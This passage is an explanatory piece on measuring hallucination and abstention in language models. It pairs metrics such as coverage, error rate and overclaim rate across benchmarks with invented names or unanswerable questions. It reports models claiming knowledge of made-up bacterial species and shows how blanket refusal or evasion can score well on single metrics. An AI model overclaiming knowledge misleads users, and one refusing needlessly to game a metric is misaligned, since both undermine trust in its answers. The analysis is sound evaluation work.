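On some tests, C's strategy is the right one. For *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026) made up 200 names of bacteria. Some were pairs of English words, such as "Amber Field", and some sounded Latin, such as *Solispira lumina*. Others attached an invented word to part of a real name, such as *Mycobacterium ferrum*. The researchers asked 57 models to rate their knowledge of each species as limited, moderate or extensive, or to reply "NA" if the name wasn't real or they had no information. The correct reply was "NA" for all 200 names.

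The share of invented names that a model claimed to know ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5 nano to 92% for a Llama model with three billion parameters. The Llama result is clear evidence of a problem, because no real knowledge could justify those claims. GPT-5 nano's result is harder to interpret, because it may partly reflect a general tendency to reply "NA". When the researchers gave 22 of the models 3,884 names of real species, GPT-5 nano and GPT-4 replied "NA" to about twice as many as the others did. Some of those replies may have been sincere, since nobody knows which species a model learned about in training.

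The project also publishes a score from 0 to 3. The Helmholtz Centre for Infection Research's *Score Calculation* gives three points for "NA", two for a claim of limited knowledge, one for moderate knowledge and none for extensive knowledge. C would get three points if the grader read "it is unclear" as "NA". The scale also rewards false claims when they are modest. A model that claimed limited knowledge of all 200 species would average two points, although every reply would be false.

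Results on invented terms also depend on how the question is asked. *PhantomBench* tested 23 models on more than 60,000 non-existent terms. They could often recognise that a concept didn't exist when asked directly, but had more trouble when asked about its other attributes. Münch and colleagues asked about the species directly, so a model that passed their test might still describe the cell shape of *Solispira lumina* if asked. In *PhantomBench*, the largest models and those trained to reason often made up more than smaller or general-purpose ones. A test needs real terms alongside the invented ones to show whether the smaller models are better at spotting inventions or just more reluctant to answer.

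### Pairs of numbers that expose each strategy

Each of the three respondents can look good on a single metric, but A and C each look bad on at least one metric in each pair below. The first pair is coverage (the share of settled statements on which the respondent takes a side) and the error rate among those answers. The second pair is the share of settled statements that the respondent calls unsettled and its overclaim rate (the share of unsettled statements on which it takes a side).

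| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 75% | 0% |
| Error rate among answers | 25% | 10% | No answers |
| Settled statements called unsettled | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Overclaim rate | 100% | 25% | 0% |

Coverage shows how often C abstains, and the error rate shows how often A's bold answers are wrong. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) likewise does not treat low coverage as a failure without also reporting the risk of error. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of general knowledge, accuracy alone hides a large difference between two small models. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave satisfactory answers to 38.8% of the questions, but Llama abstained on about 31% and Gemma on under 3%. The error rate among their answers was therefore about 44% for Llama and 60% for Gemma.

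The share of settled statements that a respondent calls unsettled is an upper limit on its rate of false hedges, because some of these replies may be honest mistakes. A respondent who says "I don't know" to all 100 statements scores a perfect 0% on both this measure and overclaiming, because it never calls a settled statement unsettled and never overclaims. Its coverage is also zero, so a benchmark with unsettled statements should publish this pair of measures alongside the pair that includes coverage.

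Evaluators who want one number can take the share of unsettled statements that a respondent calls unsettled and subtract the share of settled statements it calls unsettled. B gets 75 percentage points, and A and C get zero, as does any respondent that replies without regard to the statement. This difference doesn't measure whether B's other answers are right, so it can't replace the error rate.

Tests with unanswerable questions also need two measures: how often a model answers those questions and how often it abstains when a right answer is available. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) removed the correct answers to some reading-comprehension questions. Two Gemini models differed by 0.3 percentage points in accuracy but by 42 points in how often they answered the questions that no longer had a right answer. Adding a "none" option made all eleven models answer fewer of these questions,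 but it also made ten of them abstain more often when the right answer was available. Reporting only the first change would have made part of a general shift towards abstention look like better judgment.

A needless abstention is hard to identify without knowing what the model could have answered. B's 20 "don't know" replies look reasonable if B would have got six of those statements right, but overcautious if it would have got 18 right. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) first identifies the questions each model can answer correctly, then uses them to measure the loss from unnecessary abstention.

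The table below lists common metrics, the strategy each can reward, and a second number that would reveal that strategy. It includes MASK's honesty score, which counts evasions as favourably as honest answers, and the script concordance test, on which always answering 0 scores higher than answering at random.

| Metric | Strategy it can reward | Number to publish beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Answering everything | Error rate among answers |
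| R − W on true/false statements | Taking a side on every statement | Overclaim rate |
| Hallucination rate | Rarely answering | Accuracy |
| TruthfulQA's truth score | "I have no comment" | Share both true and informative |
| MASK's 1 − P(Lie) | Evasion | Share of honest statements |
| "NA" replies to invented names | Refusing everything | "NA" replies to real names |
| Script concordance score | Always answering 0 | Score for answering 0 throughout |

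The overclaim rate depends on the accuracy of its answer key, which is especially open to dispute. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) examined the "known unknowns" in AbstentionBench and judged 17.2% of the labels suspicious. One question asks how technology for reaching extreme ocean depths will affect marine archaeology. The key requires abstention, but all four models examined gave substantive answers, which seems reasonable for a question that invites analysis. If three of the 20 statements labeled unsettled in the example were actually settled, and B had taken the correct side on them, its overclaim rate would fall from 25% (5/20) to 12% (2/17).
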